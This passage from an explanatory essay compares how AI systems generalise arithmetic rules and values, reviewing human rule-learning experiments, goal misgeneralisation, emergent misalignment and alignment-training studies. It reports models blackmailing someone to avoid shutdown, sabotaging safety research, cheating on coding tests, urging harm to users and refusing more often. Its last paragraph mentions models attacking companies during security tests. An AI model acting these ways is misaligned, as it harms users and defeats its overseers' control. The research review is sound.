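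But the two tasks make different demands. A long sum consists of hundreds of trivial steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A proof requires much better ideas, but the writer can try several approaches and repair faulty steps, and may never need to calculate with a large number. The gap has also narrowed, as the results for 100-digit sums show. Still, for a while AI systems were winning medals in mathematics olympiads and getting 20-digit sums wrong. If success at proofs predicted success at sums so poorly, there is little reason to expect success at sums to predict honesty well. This counts against the evidence reading, on which skill at arithmetic is evidence about values, but not against using the same kind of test for both.

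### Adding 100-digit numbers in your head

Hardly anyone could add two 100-digit numbers mentally, because they would have to remember 200 digits plus about a hundred more for the answer. Nobody concludes from this that people lack the rule of addition, because they can do the sum with pen and paper, explain how to continue to any length, and recognise a mistake when someone points it out. Their mistakes also tend to change from one attempt to the next, unlike those of a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger.

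By the same standard, a low score when a model must write only the answer is weak evidence that it lacks the rule. The numbers stay in the model's input, which makes its task easier than mental arithmetic, but it has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first. With written reasoning, the closest equivalent to pen and paper, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon together got all 60 of their 100-digit sums right. Their occasional errors on much longer sums look like failures of performance, not competence. There is a weaker case that a model like Qwen2.5-7B has the rule, because it lost its ability to add ordinary numbers when researchers trained it on symbols.

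Models sometimes fail even when they can write out their steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to add up many small products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4, and to show their steps. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, and the accuracy of all seven collapsed between 20 and 30, although the largest model was about 30 times the size of the smallest. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a fixed limit on working memory in the design of transformers. The shared threshold suggests a limit of execution, but someone who writes down each result doesn't have to remember them all, so the models may have made poor use of their written steps. The success of newer models on 1,000-digit sums also makes a fixed limit at 30 items hard to believe.

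Someone who thinks the model understands addition could blame any failure on errors in carrying out the rule, so testers need to decide in advance what would count as a missing rule. Repeating the same sum would help. If the model gives the same wrong digits each time, even with plenty of room for written working, it probably has a faulty rule. If the error moves or disappears, it was probably a slip.

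For someone who relies on the answer, a slip can be as harmful as a faulty rule. A person who had added two 1,000-digit numbers would expect to have made a mistake and would check, but GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers gave a user no reason to check. The formula for carries also applies to conduct. If a system acts honestly in 99.9% of its decisions and its lapses are independent, it has about a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a lapse, however well it knows what honesty requires. One lie doesn't spoil the other 999 decisions the way one wrong carry spoils a sum, so how much this matters depends on how much harm a single lie could do.

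## Experiments with ambiguous examples of a value, in people and machines

A system can also do harm by consistently following a value that its trainers did not intend. To find out which value a learner has picked up, experimenters can use the same design as for sums. They give the learner examples that fit both the intended value and a rival rule, then test it on a case where the two lead to different responses.

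| Learner | Two rules that fit the examples | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil who has seen only two-column subtraction | Borrow from the next column, or from the leftmost column | 365 − 109 |
| A small network trained on two-digit sums | Add the hundreds, or write the carry in the hundreds place | 241 + 320 |
| A person who has seen someone break a new rule by causing damage | Don't cause the damage, or don't allow it either | Someone who stands by while the damage happens |
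| A program rewarded for reaching a red cross | Go to crosses, or go to red things | A maze with a blue cross and a red ring |

Trainers can often keep a learner from adopting the wrong rule by including examples where the right and wrong rules give different answers, but only if they have thought of the wrong rule. The experiments deliberately leave out such examples to see what a learner assumes without them.

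### Acts, omissions and a pair of dice

Suppose someone breaks an unfamiliar rule by pouring paint on a carpet. The rule might forbid only putting paint on carpets, or it might also forbid standing by while a tin of paint tips over. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, studied how people choose between such readings. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people whose examples of violations were all actions extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. They included such failures only if the examples did. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that one example of a deliberate action was enough for people to choose the narrow reading.

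Nichols and colleagues think the narrow reading can be a rational inference. They rely on the size principle, which favours the smallest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) explains the principle with an example from the earlier study. Someone rolls a die eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. The die could have four sides or ten. A four-sided die has a (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536, chance of producing this exact sequence, and a ten-sided die has a (1/10)^8, or 1 in 100 million, chance. If both dice seemed equally likely at the start, the four-sided one is now about 1,500 times as likely as the ten-sided one.

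In the same way, violations by action are a subset of violations by action or inaction. If a rule covered both, some of the examples should have been failures to act, so their absence counts against the wider rule. This assumes that the examples are roughly a random sample of all violations. If parents mention actions more often because actions are easier to notice, the absence of omissions is much weaker evidence. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies. People evidently learn the wider kind of rule, and a theory of moral learning has to explain how.

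The size principle can't fully explain why one example is enough, because a single roll of 3 favours the four-sided die by only 2.5 to 1. People seem to expect rules to be about actions before they see any examples. Ayars and Nichols tested whether this expectation could come from experience. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome, and others three rules against producing one. The first group was more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing its outcome. Three such rules had more effect than one, and people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. Ayars and Nichols call this kind of expectation an overhypothesis, a term from Nelson Goodman, who also invented "grue". The results show that other rules can change the usual expectation, but not that it is learned in the first place.

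### A ban on ribbons

A learner also has to work out whom a rule covers. Young children must have some idea of this, since they enforce norms on others as well as following them (Rakoczy and Schmidt, 2013). In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon characters. In most versions, the Hibbles and the Glerks lived there, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then labeled four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule." The rule could forbid ribbons for that group or for everyone, and participants had to judge whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was also breaking it.

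By the size principle, the answer should depend on how large the first group is. If it makes up 20% of the island and the rule covers everyone, the probability that four violators in a row come from that group is 0.2^4, or 1 in 625, which would be a strange coincidence. If it makes up 80%, the probability is 0.8^4, or 41%. The table shows the share of people who applied the rule to the other group, next to the prediction for an ideal learner who initially finds both rules equally likely. The researchers gave 120 children aged five to eight two of the three versions.

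| Size of the group with the violators | Ideal learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults responded to group size in the direction the principle predicts. So did the seven- and eight-year-olds, who applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor from elsewhere, in 24% of usable trials in the 20% version and 55% in the 80% version. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62% and 58%, so group size made no clear difference to their judgements. Group size did affect how they worded the rule, in the answers the researchers could interpret.

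Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason statistically but start with a bias towards rules for everyone. The table clearly shows the bias, but the statistical reasoning is less exact than this suggests. To reach 28% in the first version, an ideal learner would have to start out thinking a rule for everyone about 240 times as likely as a narrow one. To reach 48% in the third, it would have to start out thinking it only about twice as likely, so no single starting bias fits both results. Perhaps some participants always assume that rules are for everyone and the rest pay attention to the numbers, or perhaps everyone gives the numbers less weight than an ideal learner would.

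Other experiments had suggested that children automatically tie norms to groups. When researchers told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. But these children heard a general statement about each group, which is better evidence for separate norms than four violations are. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that children's inferences either fitted their evidence or leaned towards rules for everyone. People therefore seem to assume that a new rule covers a narrow range of conduct but a wide range of people, although the examples contain neither assumption.

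### The rules of mice

The most ambiguous cases are those that no rule mentions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a book containing only two rules. The rules allow mice to visit the red and yellow barns in one version and forbid both in another. The adults then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

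Logically, neither pair of rules settles the question. But the 40 adults who read the permissions gave an average rating of 1.9, and the 40 who read the prohibitions gave 5.7. This replicated a 2018 study by Nichols and Gerald Gaus. People took a list of permissions to mean that everything else was forbidden, and a list of prohibitions to mean that everything else was allowed. Nichols and Gaus explain this by assuming that a teacher who knows the rules will state the most informative ones, so it would be odd to list only two permitted places if mice could go almost anywhere.

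People's inferences from obligations were less clear. When the rules said that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, 40 other adults rated a visit to the green barn at 4.0, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to deny that it was forbidden. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from the same obligations. People agree well enough about permissions and prohibitions for a teacher to rely on their assumptions, but a teacher who sets obligations would have to say whether other actions are allowed. A trainer who writes rules for an AI system has even less reason to expect the system to make the same assumptions as an adult.

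Knowing what a rule is for would help a learner tell where else it applies. If the red and yellow barns are off limits because cats sleep there, Marky only has to find out whether there is a cat in the green one. *Learning social rules* makes this point with geometry. A pupil who sees that the formula for the area of a parallelogram works by turning the shape into a rectangle understands it in the explanatory sense, and can tell where else the method applies. The blog post adds that asking about a rule's purpose can also show that the rule is bad. For example, if only men may vote, it is hard to find a purpose for the right to vote that applies to them and not to women.

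The experiments treat whatever the teacher calls a violation as correct, so they don't test that kind of criticism. May gives the example of Americans who came to accept gay people after a child, friend or colleague came out. Many of them seem to have noticed a conflict between loving that person and condemning other gay people. They changed a rule they had learned, and an experimenter who scored them only on that rule would have counted the change as an error.

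### The coin and the red cross

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published what became the standard example of goal misgeneralization in a machine. They trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play the video game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward, and rewarded the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going to the far right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned the wrong goal.

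A developer would like to know in advance which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in 108 agents trained in small mazes. Each training maze contained one object, such as a red cross. An agent gained one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and 96 trained on one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran each pair 100 times.

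Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have wandered at random or chosen inconsistently. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should pick A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object each agent would pick more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 90% of the time. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even in situations that their training had left open.

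Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour did, a known tendency of the type of network that Brown and Young used. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest. As with position encodings in addition, the design of the network partly determined which rule it learned from ambiguous examples.

Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings should value rings less than an agent trained on blue crosses and then red rings. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents could therefore both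 do well on their latest task but have different preferences in other settings.

Brown and Young also built a simple model of how such preferences change during training, and it predicted the agents' choices well, including those of agents with new kinds of training history. This suggests that developers might be able to forecast which of several rival rules a learner will choose, but they would first need to know which features matter. In a maze, these are a few colours and shapes, whereas an example of honesty has far more features that a system could learn from.

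### A lawyer who likes frequent updates

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to language models and values such as fairness and loyalty. Each question describes several choices an imaginary user has made between two AI tools. The tool the user picked always combines the same value with the same style. The last choice swaps the styles, and the model has to predict which tool the user will pick.

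One set of questions is about a user who is choosing AI assistants for legal work.

| Stage | One assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates (the user always picks this) | Corrects past errors, gives updates only when necessary |
| Test | Avoids harm, gives updates only when necessary | Corrects errors, gives frequent updates |

The earlier choices fit a user who cares most about avoiding harm and a user who likes frequent updates equally well. In the test, a model that goes by the value predicts that the user will choose the assistant in the first column, and a model that goes by the style predicts the other. The researchers score each model by the share of its predictions that follow the value, so one that always did so would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5.

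They used 11 values, six of them moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. The styles were 20 pairs of opposites that crowdworkers had rated as shallow preferences. They made 400 combinations of values, styles and settings (such as law or healthcare) and wrote ten test questions for each. They asked each of nine models every question three times, with a different number of earlier choices each time, for a total of 12,000 questions per model.

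The models followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below chance. The researchers also tried two changes to the wording on a smaller set of questions. In one, they told the models to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences. In the other, they asked the models to write a short rationale before answering.

| Model | Ordinary question | Told to go by values | Asked for a rationale |
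|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one scored higher in three, and the average difference was 0.07. Showing the models up to 40 earlier choices made almost no difference, as one would expect, since every extra choice fits both rules. Asking for a rationale lowered the score, apparently because the rationales often mentioned the style.

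The choice of value mattered more. The models followed the user's value 51% of the time when it was tradition and 42% when it was universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). On average, two models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions. If each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would have agreed on only about 58%. Something in the questions evidently pushes different models towards the same answer, so the 30% average combines questions on which most models follow the value with others on which hardly any do.

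### Whether 0.30 is a bad score

The models in this experiment predict what somebody else will choose, which is different from acting on their own values. An honest car dealer can predict that a customer will buy a car for its colour. A model could therefore score 0 and still behave well, or score 1 and use its knowledge of people's values to manipulate them.

The benchmark does test something an assistant needs when it acts for other people. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. Even with the best intentions, an assistant that concluded this was a preference for family medicine might steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things just as well.

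The models' answers are harder to call wrong than a mistake in 241 + 320, because no rule like the definition of addition determines what an imaginary lawyer would choose. The more sensible prediction depends on how often real people choose such tools for their values rather than their style, and the benchmark has no data on that. In the legal example, going by the style seems quite reasonable, because almost everyone wants an assistant that both avoids harm and corrects its errors, but people differ in how often they want to hear from it. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and they suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

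The wording may also have made the styles easier to spot, because the instructions for generating the options forbade naming the values but not the styles. In the legal example, the value and the style are also not fully separate. One of the earlier choices credits the regular updates with helping to prevent problems. In the test, the assistant that is supposed to correct past errors also resolves "potential" ones, which is a way of avoiding harm, so a reader who had correctly worked out that the lawyer cares about avoiding harm could still pick that assistant.

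The result with explicit instructions is the best reply to these objections. Once the question says to go by the user's underlying values, style is no longer a legitimate basis for the answer, yet the score rose only to 0.33. Unclear wording may explain some of the remaining answers, but probably not most of them. When told which value a user preferred, language models predicted the choice correctly 95% of the time, against 91% for people. This suggests that the models could recognise a value in the options but had trouble inferring from earlier choices which value the user held. People might have the same trouble, because the human participants also knew the value in advance and their 91% does not show how they would have done on the main task.

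Knowing which answer a learner prefers is useful even when neither is an error. People also make assumptions about new rules that go beyond the evidence, and a teacher who knows those assumptions can choose examples accordingly. For instance, a teacher who wants a rule to cover omissions has to include an omission among the examples. The equivalent for these models would be choices in which the user keeps the value and gives up the style. The benchmark leaves such choices out by design, which makes it a worst case, since values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real life.

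All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A more basic limit is that the models only read the examples as part of a question, so their weights did not change. Developers who want a system to hold a value use examples to adjust its weights, and a system trained that way might learn differently from the same ambiguous examples.

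## Training experiments on how far taught values carry

Unlike the Deep Value Benchmark, some experiments train a value into the model. Researchers teach the value in some settings, then measure the model's behaviour in settings increasingly different from those, much as an arithmetic test uses sums longer than the ones in training. They compare this behaviour with that of a model that had different training or none.

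In arithmetic, the number of digits measures how far a problem is from the training data. For a model trained on 20-digit sums, a 60-digit sum is further away than a 30-digit sum, and nothing else about the task has to change. Values have no such scale. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates the difficulty using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork is just outside the training range in one respect, the number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is new in several respects at once, and no single number describes how far it is from the training pictures.

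Situations that call for honesty vary in topic, in who a lie would hurt, and in whether the model is giving advice or taking action. Tests can easily be ordered by the amount of money at stake, but it isn't obvious whether a legal question or a programming task is further from a medical conversation. Most experimenters therefore have to rank their tests by judgement.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

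OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the idea that AI systems behave like the AIs described in their training texts. Those texts include many stories about AIs that turn against people. If that idea is right, stories about good AIs might improve a model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. Midtraining comes between pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and the later training that prepares it for use.

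The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the right action, the second on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses the wrong action, and the third on neither set. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one plot, an AI that monitors another system chooses truth over deception.

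All three versions then had the same training in mathematics, coding and answering questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

| Tests, from nearest to furthest | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to create the documents | The "good AI" version did best and the "bad AI" version worst |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Smaller differences |
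| Seven tests of replies to written prompts | The "good AI" and "bad AI" versions scored about the same on five |
| Tests in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

On the two remaining tests of written replies, the "good AI" version did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the "bad AI" version did better on questions that require concern for people's long-term welfare. Both versions did at least as well on all seven tests as the version without documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent for the model, whichever choice the AI in the story makes.

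The effect clearly faded, but distance may not be the only reason. The tests also changed form, from multiple choice to written replies to actions, and a model could learn which option to pick without learning to act on it. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Rewards for good behaviour

Another OpenAI study from 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found much broader transfer. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for good behaviour. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning material. The comparison model had the same amount of training, all on the standard material.

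On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the other model scored 0.406. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests constructed independently of the training material, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 other tests, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. In one test, the model is given programming problems that it can pass only by cheating. The score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. This is more impressive than improvement on a new topic alone, because cheating is useful in this test in a way that it isn't in a medical conversation. But 0.400 is a poor score for a system that people are supposed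 to trust.

The improvement depended on rewarding the beneficial traits. Training with those rewards improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten.

A model can also score well on tests of harmful behaviour by refusing to answer. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. It also refused 2.7% of the time in everyday conversation, up from 1.5%, so users would notice some of the extra caution. When the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals explain only part of the improvement.

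Another possibility is that the model had learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The tests differ in other ways too, but the larger figure is probably a poor guide to what ordinary users would see. The published error bars cover variation between test answers but not between training runs, and in the experiments on long sums, repeated runs could give very different results.

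### Why the rewards had more effect than the stories

The most obvious difference is that the model learned to predict stories about what other AIs did in the first study, whereas in the second it wrote replies itself and was rewarded for good ones. Timing probably mattered too, because the stories came before a long period of training in mathematics and coding, which could weaken their effect. The rewards for good behaviour continued throughout the reinforcement learning.

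The rewarded conversations were also more varied, with 15 traits and realistic conflicts between them. Health conversations alone had wide effects, so variety of subject can't be the whole explanation. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion. If OpenAI had compared the "good AI" version only with the version that had no documents, it could have reported that stories about good AIs improve conduct in conversation. The "bad AI" version showed that the choices made in the stories were probably not responsible for the improvement. The second study has no version rewarded for bad behaviour, but the version rewarded for general helpfulness serves as a similar control, showing that the conversations alone were not enough.

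How far the tests in the second study were from the training is also debatable. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that truthfulness about medicine and refusing to cheat at coding may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. In their view, this would support the hypothesis that a few broad tendencies govern many kinds of conduct. Their comparison of existing OpenAI models supports that hypothesis only weakly. The average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so for a typical pair of tests, a model's score on one poorly predicts its score on the other.

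### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training can also spread unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

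The training examples fit at least two rules, "put flaws in code" and "harm the person asking". According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not show the same spread. The educational examples also contained flaws, but a helpful programmer could have written that code, so it did not support the rule about harming people.

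That explanation is plausible, but Domingues and colleagues say the cause remains contested. Another view is that the broad rule is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* cites research in which general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable than misbehaviour confined to one task. Like quus, the narrow rule needs an extra clause to limit where it applies.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the experiment, the models first learned about ways to exploit a scoring system, then trained on tasks where such exploits worked. They began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training as they learned to cheat, including trying to sabotage safety research. MacDiarmid's team reduced the spread with a version of inoculation prompting, in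 which trainers tell the model to misbehave during training. Like the educational framing, this instruction gives another reason for the bad behaviour, so the examples are weaker evidence for a general rule of doing harm.

The training material also affects which behaviors spread. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave in quite different ways. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so chance may account for some of the differences. Even so, a developer can predict little about how a model will misbehave from a single misalignment score.

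Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer the best candidate so far for a measure of distance from the training data, comparable to the number of digits in arithmetic. Before the harmful training, they recorded a model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and used these to calculate how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. They then trained the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt was from that average. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harm.

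That figure makes the measure look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual answers, and they reported the result from each model's best layer. Distance also hardly predicted the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could considerably change how harmful the answers were, but the correlations between distance and these changes were only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the trained models' earlier answers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Arithmetic problems can be ordered by number of digits, but nobody yet has a scale for values that works for both large and small changes.

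The format of the examples also matters. Li and colleagues found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment when presented as code instead of advice. The tests were ordinary questions, so the advice was presumably closer to them in form. A developer who looked only at the content of the examples would have missed this difference.

### Examples with reasons

The apparent reason for an act seems to affect how bad behaviour spreads, so it makes sense to teach good reasons along with good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after finding that Claude models sometimes acted in seriously unethical ways in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns from emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. Other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage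 research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of the tests.

The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant always behaved properly. They then tried responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations were much further from the test because the model had no unethical action to take.

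| Further training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of misconduct. If closeness to the test were all that mattered, the advice would have done worse than the other material.

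Better reasoning may not be the only cause. Claude had rewritten the assistant's advice to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that last revision, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely below the original rate. The revision could have improved both the reasons and the advice itself, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The results for similar dilemmas are better evidence for the effect of reasoning, because the assistant chose properly in both sets and the sets differed mainly in how it discussed the choice.

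Kutasov and colleagues also had more success than OpenAI when training on documents. Texts about the constitution, together with stories about good AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents also explained the AI's choices, so the presence of reasons can't account for the difference. But the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's concerned mathematics, coding and questions that test reasoning. OpenAI's "good AI" version also did better in the blackmail scenario, though it did so on few other tests further from its training.

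de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a much smaller test of the same idea. They trained Qwen3-4B to put a box around its final answer to mathematics problems, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. The examples fit both "box answers in mathematics" and "box every answer". After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of the other answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

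That sentence states the rule more than it explains it, and a model that writes it first will tend to follow the rule. But a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised the figure, to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Without the neutral sentence as a comparison, they would have credited the whole improvement to the stated rule. Anthropic's results involve much richer reasoning and behaviour that matters more, but the same caution applies to explaining why the method worked.

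A taught behaviour may also disappear. In a separate experiment on a larger model, de la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on harmless material could erase an alignment behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. Passing a test straight after training therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last.

### Predicting what else a value will change

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues asked whether developers could forecast the side effects of teaching a value. They chose 66 values from Claude's constitution, ranging from honesty about uncomfortable truths to avoiding padding. They took four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and trained a separate copy of each model on each value. One training method had the model imitate good responses, and the other taught it to prefer better responses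 to worse ones. Only 49 values had enough data for the second method, so the main comparison uses models trained on those 49 and tested on all 66.

The tests consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For instance, a gardener wants a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, when an honest answer might have to admit uncertainty. If a is a model's average score for a value before training and a′ is its score afterwards, the effect of the training is

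(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

(a′ − a) / a if the score falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5 because it loses half the original score.

Training strengthened the intended value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, but it also changed many others. In one set of results for Qwen-3-8B, the intended value rose by an average of 0.33, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. Some of this movement comes from the test, because choosing one value in a scenario usually means giving up another. For example, a lower score for brevity might only mean that the model now puts more weight on explaining risks.

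To predict these effects, Liu and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents two values. In one method, they recorded the model's activations for responses that supported a value and for responses that opposed it, then took the difference. This gave each value a direction in the model's activations, and two values counted as similar if their directions were close. The researchers then ranked all the pairs of values by similarity and checked whether the ranking matched the measured effects of training.

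The best methods based on activations had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing the written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Two values can therefore sound alike even though training on one has little effect on the other. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, a method with a correlation of 0.45 would correctly pick which of two pairs of values shows the larger effect about 65% of the time. A correlation of 0.05 would give about 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

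The highest correlation this approach could reach was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty may strengthen caution more than training on caution strengthens honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated this limit by averaging the effects in the two directions and correlating the averages with the original results. A method that took direction into account could in principle exceed this limit.

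Results from another trained model are a much better guide than any of these measures. The effects in different experiments had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.94 between experiments that used the same training method, even across models of different sizes and from different developers, and 0.58 to 0.69 between experiments that used different methods. A developer could therefore learn a lot about how a value will generalize in a large model by teaching it to a small one first, provided both have the same kind of training.

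This is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues left out some of the values that matter most for trust. They dropped those about not posing an existential threat to humanity, because models refused to write the bad examples that the method needs. Their forecasts also cover average effects across many scenarios, and a value can rise on average but fail in a particular case.

The experiments show that values spread beyond the cases used to teach them, sometimes into quite different kinds of work. Developers can influence the spread through rewards, reasons and the choice of examples, and they can predict some of it. But they can't yet tell how far a particular value will spread, or what else it will change, without training a model and testing it.

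## Observations of how models act outside ordinary tests

Value tests use designed situations, so it helps to compare their results with how models act in unplanned ones. Some comparisons became possible after accidents in 2026, in which several AI models attacked real companies and people during security tests. Developers and outside researchers then studied the records closely.

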